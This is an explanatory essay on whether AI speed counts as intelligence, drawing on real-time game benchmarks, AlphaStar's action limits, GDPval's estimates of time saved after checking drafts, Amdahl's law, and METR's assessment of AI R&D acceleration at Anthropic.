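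With only ten games, seven wins are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%, so the shape of the decline is uncertain, but the difference between ten wins and none is not luck. The model was already old, and its opponent was the easiest computer player built into the game. GPT-3.5 had won about half its games against a much harder computer player when the game waited for its replies, but the model won none when the author tried that opponent in real time.

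The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and it would have responded to any given description in the same way. It lost because its commands arrived too late. A commenter objects that the decline is "partially illusory", because a slow player should use a different strategy from a fast one and GPT-3.5 had never learned to play at the slower pace. The objection is fair and consistent with Russell and Subramanian's result that the best program depends on the time available. The test measures how much slowness hurts a model that doesn't adapt to it.

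Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, ran a similar experiment on newer models, using 50 game and web tasks that people can also attempt. In one setting, simulated time advances according to the number of tokens the model writes, regardless of how fast its hardware really is. Allowing more tokens per simulated second is therefore like giving the same model a faster chip. These are the shares of tasks completed at low reasoning effort:

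| Model | 32 tokens per second | 64 | 128 | Clock stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 44% | 56% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 24% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 54% | 58% | 60% |

Each task is worth two percentage points, so the small dips probably mean little. The value of speed evidently depends on the model as well as the task. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 gained a lot from speed, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did nearly as well at the slowest rate as with the clock stopped.

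Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 62% to 70% when the clock was stopped, but reduced it from 44% to 30% when the clock ran at 64 tokens per simulated second. Extra thinking can still be worth the delay, as Kimi K3 improved from 24% to 36% at the same speed.

### When the ranking reverses

*System1-Arena* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for agents pause the environment while the model decides. Pan and colleagues show how misleading this can be by comparing GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that takes about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, which picks from a list of options in about half a second. The models played six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. A score of 100 means a model reached the target the researchers set for that game.

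| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---:|---:|
| Paused during responses | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times live speed | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice live speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |

When the games pause, GPT-6.1-sol makes better decisions in five of the six. But in live Snake, it typically takes 14 seconds to respond, and the snake moves 21 squares in that time.

Speed alone was not enough to do well. The fastest model responded in a quarter of a second and scored 7.4, while the model with the best live score, 16.6, took 0.8 seconds. Tang and colleagues found the same in their live tasks. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra took about twice as long per decision as GPT-Realtime-2, a model built for quick conversation, but it completed 42% of the tasks and GPT-Realtime-2 completed 15%.

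A slow model can also think in advance. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused games and write short instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's live score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, though its weights were unchanged and it had no help during play. Stockfish's fast network benefits from a slower one in a similar way. The AgileThinker system in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) instead runs both quick reactions and slower planning during the game. As the games became harder and faster, it did better than agents that used only one.

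In Tang and colleagues' games, 27 human volunteers succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 32% for the best AI agent. The volunteers acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. But on the web tasks, such as winning an auction without exceeding a price limit, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and the volunteers only 7%. The researchers attribute this to the model's knowledge and its ability to interpret detailed instructions quickly. On knowledge tasks with a deadline, fast understanding of the rules can matter more than the speed of each action.

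### AlphaStar's action limits

An earlier argument about speed concerned AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, 5-0 each in December 2018. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* quotes DeepMind as saying that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than the professionals, and took 350 milliseconds to react.

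Critics objected that AlphaStar's average speed hid superhuman bursts. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked this against recordings of the games. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute over five seconds and MaNa at 615. But MaNa reached that rate early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where nearly every command was useful. Korzekwa found no professional who clearly exceeded 450 in combat, while AlphaStar passed 500 six times.

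Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but thought this was harder to show than many critics assumed. AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera around.

More fundamentally, critics worried that speed concealed weak strategy. A commenter on *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a forum discussion of one critique, wrote that such bursts of speed can turn StarCraft into a contest of controlling individual units. MaNa later beat a version with a restricted camera by exploiting a mistake it kept repeating. But that version had received only half as much training, so its defeat doesn't show how much the original had relied on its advantages.

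DeepMind responded by setting stricter limits after consulting professional players and the game's publisher. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. This version still reached the game's top league and ranked above 99.8% of human players. AlphaStar therefore didn't need bursts of superhuman speed to play very well, though Korzekwa doubted that the restricted version would have beaten TLO in a rematch.

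The researchers also trained agents under different limits in a simplified version of the experiment. Agents were rated 1,145 with a tenth of the normal allowance, 1,536 with half and 1,540 with the full allowance, but only 1,392 with no limit at all. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the unlimited agents spent their training perfecting the control of units instead of learning a variety of strategies. If so, the critics were right that speed can take the place of strategy, and here it made the agents weaker.

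### Intelligence or fitness for one environment?

In the StarCraft and token-clock tests, changing speed alone changed what a model could achieve, so speed was a meaningful component of performance. But stopping the clock had a similar effect. The same model, Claude Opus 5 with high reasoning effort, completed 14% of Tang and colleagues' tasks live and 70% with the clock stopped. As in Hutter's comparison of agent and environment clocks, the agent's speed matters relative to the speed of its environment.

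Korzekwa finds AI that makes better decisions more interesting than AI that wins by being faster. A commenter on the forum copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* thinks the debate about fairness is misguided, because critics can always ask for another handicap. If AlphaStar had to use a virtual mouse, someone could still complain that human eyes can't take in the whole screen.

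A better argument for counting speed starts from Legg and Hutter's definition, which rewards success across many environments. Real environments such as roads and markets keep changing while an agent computes. Each has its own time limits, so a faster agent can succeed in more of them. This is a good reason to include speed when rating what a complete system can do, but a weaker reason to call speed intelligence, since a better camera would also help in many environments. Also, no fixed weight for speed could rank GPT-6.1-sol and Jev correctly in both paused and live games.

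Judging how long to think depends on the method rather than on raw speed. In a board game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds. A chip a third faster would have finished that move in time, but so would stopping the checks sooner, and a model that had learned to stop sooner could also cope with a five-second limit.

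## Professional and research work: what a hundredfold speed-up delivers

Professional work rarely has to be finished within seconds, and an audit report or a legal brief can take days, so a fast machine is attractive mainly for the working time it might save. Language models can draft such documents roughly a hundred times faster than people, but most of that advantage disappears when someone has to check the drafts and redo the bad ones.

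### A test based on real jobs

The best-documented comparison comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering design.

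For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with the human's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. Some graders may have guessed the source, because the models' work had recognisable patterns and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best among the models of the time, with graders rating 47.6% of its products at least as good as the professional's. It was especially good at layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, so these tasks test much more than factual recall.

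Newer models would presumably score higher, but OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of only 12%, but its test is different from GDPval and much harder, with tasks in fields such as chip design and trading.

### What checking costs

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how many times faster a professional would finish a job with each of four OpenAI models. A figure below 1 means the job takes longer with the model than without it.

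| Model | Win rate against professionals | Speed-up, drafting only | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with unlimited tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The "one try" column assumes that the professional asks the model for a draft, checks it and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

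time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, R is the time needed to check the draft, H is the time the task takes by hand, and w is the model's win rate. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and 1 − w was 0.61, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That is a speed-up of 1.12 over doing the task by hand.

If GPT-5 answered instantly, the total would fall to 355 minutes and the speed-up would rise only to 1.14. Improving the quality of its work would help more. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its products carefully, its win rate rose by five percentage points. In this calculation, a five-point rise to 44% would give a speed-up of 1.19, or 1.17 if the extra checks doubled the model's time.

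GPT-4o was more than three times as fast as GPT-5, but it won so few comparisons that using it would slow the professional down. Checking a model's work takes 27% as long as doing the task, so a model has to win more than about 27% of comparisons to save any time.

The estimate probably understates the speed-up, because it assumes that a professional discards every draft that fails to beat the human version. When other graders looked at GPT-5's losing products, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If professionals redid only that share, the speed-up would be about 2.2. But about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", and the calculation leaves out the harm from a disastrous mistake that goes unnoticed.

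### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's point about parallel programs applies to any job in which only some of the work gets faster. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a machine does 80% of a ten-hour job 100 times faster. Eight hours shrink to about five minutes, but the other two hours remain, so the whole job is about 4.8 times faster. A machine ten times faster still would raise this only to 4.98, and no speed-up of the same 80% could raise it above 5. Extending the original hundredfold speed-up to 90% of the job would raise it to 9.2. Beyond a certain point, it helps more to widen the range of work a machine can do than to make it faster.

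Checking work is hard to speed up, at least while a person has to do it, and so is finding out what the client wants. GDPval's requests normally explain the task in full, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length and left out details such as where to find the data. The benchmark also excludes work that involves talking to other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that research often needs equipment and laboratories too.

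Even the drafting may not get faster. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that experienced programmers in its earlier trial took 20% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. That result is now old, and a follow-up gave no reliable answer because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their refusal probably biased the new estimate of the speed-up downwards.

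When tasks become faster, people do more of them, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that they do the same work as before. The extra work is usually less valuable, which may be why respondents to a survey by METR (2026) reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

Programmers at Anthropic illustrate both effects. In the second quarter of 2026, they added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, then by Amdahl's law the researcher would work only 1.8 times as fast overall. Kwa (2026) uses economic models that assume the code is as good as before and estimates that researchers' output more than doubled, though others at METR disagree.

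### Slow companies and fast ones

Speed could matter more in AI research than in other professions, because faster research may produce AI systems that are better at research. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) asks how quickly methods would improve at a company where AI systems did all the research. Few people have reliable intuitions about that, so the paper begins with a company whose staff are worse than today's.

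| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The difference in time represents a difference in speed. Someone who thinks at a fiftieth of normal speed does about a week's thinking in a year, and AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one year of work by AI researchers who are 50 times as fast as people. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in that 50.

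Compared with NormalCorp, SlowCorp has a fifth of the staff and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. The ratios differ because each extra employee helps less in a large organisation. Greenblatt and Lifland treat the fivefold difference as worth 5^0.7 and the 50-fold difference as worth 50^0.3, which both come to about 3.

The comparison is less balanced for quality. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone to their level. Losing a few brilliant researchers may hurt a company much more than having thousands of them would help it.

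All three companies have the same total compute, so SlowCorp has more chips only because it has less time to use them. Greenblatt and Lifland also ask readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from a training run lasting years, because its 50 years represent one year of real time.

They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's achievements. They argue that if worse staff reduce progress at least tenfold, a similar improvement in staff should increase it at least tenfold. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make about 20 times as much progress on algorithms as NormalCorp.

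Greenblatt's formula for software progress, in which research labour has an exponent of 0.55, gives a similar answer. The 50-fold speed-up and the threefold benefit from extra staff multiply effective labour by about 160. With compute unchanged, progress would be about 16 times as fast, not counting the gain from better staff. The 50-fold speed-up alone would make it 8.6 times as fast. The agreement is weak evidence because both figures reflect one researcher's assumptions.

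### Waiting for experiments

A shortage of compute for experiments could hold fast researchers back more than this formula allows. Suppose a company has enough compute for ten large experiments a year. Researchers working 50 times faster could plan all ten in about a week and then be unable to run any more large ones that year. *Slow corporations* compares this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water ruins the crop but a hundred times as much hardly helps.

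Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes a big difference. The compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, and the field kept making progress, so researchers don't seem to need one particular ratio of people to compute. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose researchers are no better than our median researcher. The aliens might believe that faster staff would hardly help them, and by the original guess they would be wrong. Unless we have reason to think humans are close to a limit, we could be making the same mistake.

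A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replies that the relevant quantity is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. That number did not grow ten-million-fold, because the models grew too. Greenblatt suggests that AI researchers could work on smaller models and run many more experiments. The commenter doubts that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on systems as weak as GPT-2. Scale-dependent improvements in language models support this doubt, because small tests can miss them.

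The tenfold guess about SlowCorp may also be too high. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee and a week to use them, so an ordinary large training run would not finish in time. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have developed different methods and might do much better. If so, the thought experiment gives less reason to expect a large gain from faster staff.

### Thinkism

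Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a broader version of the objection in 2008. He used "thinkism" for the belief that a sufficiently clever mind could solve problems by thinking alone. According to *Think Twice* (2013), a reply that quotes Kelly at length, he argued that a team of physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and that nobody could explain ageing just by reading all the existing research. Simulated cells can run faster than real ones, but scientists still have to test the simulations against real cells, whose metabolism they cannot speed up.

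*Think Twice* accepts that science needs experiments but argues that people often fail to draw conclusions from what they already know. Ancient civilisations had the materials for hot-air balloons, but nobody is known to have flown in one until 1783. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before they used microscopes to discover cells. A better thinker might have noticed these possibilities much earlier.

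The examples are better evidence for the importance of quality than of speed. The people of those centuries had, between them, an enormous amount of time to think, and they still overlooked the balloon. If the same minds had run ten times faster in an unchanged world, they might have overlooked it for just as many centuries, despite having ten times as much subjective time to think.

*Think Twice* also lists ways to speed up experiments, such as running many in parallel or choosing the most useful ones. A higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one learns from a thousand. The essay notes that countries developed radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons within a few years during the Second World War, although physical processes ran no faster than before. Some of this work had begun before the war. Kelly also hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly,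 so the disagreement is mostly about by how much.

### When speed can replace quality

GDPval's calculation shows that the benefit of a faster model depends on how long its work takes to check. With unlimited tries, the expected time for a task is (M + R)/w, where M is the model's time per try, R is the time to check each try, and w is the chance that a try is good enough. If each check takes 109 minutes, GPT-4o would take about 880 minutes, more than twice as long as doing the task by hand, while GPT-5 would take about 290. If a computer could check the work instantly and perfectly, GPT-4o would take about 10 minutes and GPT-5 about 11.5, giving the faster, weaker model a slight advantage.

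As with a reasoning model's repeated attempts, this works only on tasks that GPT-4o has some chance of doing well. Speed can replace quality when a slower system would eventually have found the answer and the answer is easy to recognise.

Researchers often have to check their ideas by experiment. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with a week of thinking followed by a week of testing, for a total of 20 weeks. Thinking 100 times faster would cut this to about 10 weeks. Better judgement at normal speed would save as much time if it halved the number of rounds. After the hundredfold speed-up, thinking even faster would save almost no time, but better judgement could still save several weeks.

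A fast researcher could also spend the full week thinking, or almost two subjective years, before each test. If that much thought reduced the number of rounds from ten to three, the project would take six weeks. Speed would have improved the researcher's judgement by allowing more computation, much as a reasoning model benefits from a longer chain of thought. Kelly's objection is strongest where no amount of thought reduces the number of experiments, because the evidence needed to choose between the possibilities doesn't exist yet.

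### How much faster is research at Anthropic?

The most direct evidence about a real company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

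The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about benchmark difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

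Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The index is made up of tasks with gradable answers, so it may be a poor guide to progress on vaguer work.

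METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. This is some evidence against the objection about experiments, at least at the present pace.

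Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress. It also includes the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

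In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this can be consistent with a doubling of progress. Progress comes from both training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, tripling the pace with the same compute takes nine (3²) times as much labour. Cotra also accounts for good ideas getting harder to find, and arrives at about ten times.

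The agreement with the polls may be partly luck, since METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. An employee who chose "12 times" may have been thinking mainly of writing code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter definition, in which a fourfold speed-up must be as useful as doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. By that standard, the post rated even a fourfold gain as very unlikely for an earlier Anthropic model.

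None of these figures measures the effect of the models' own speed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. A fast model helps here only if its code works, and twenty slow copies, each spending two days on a different idea, would also help.
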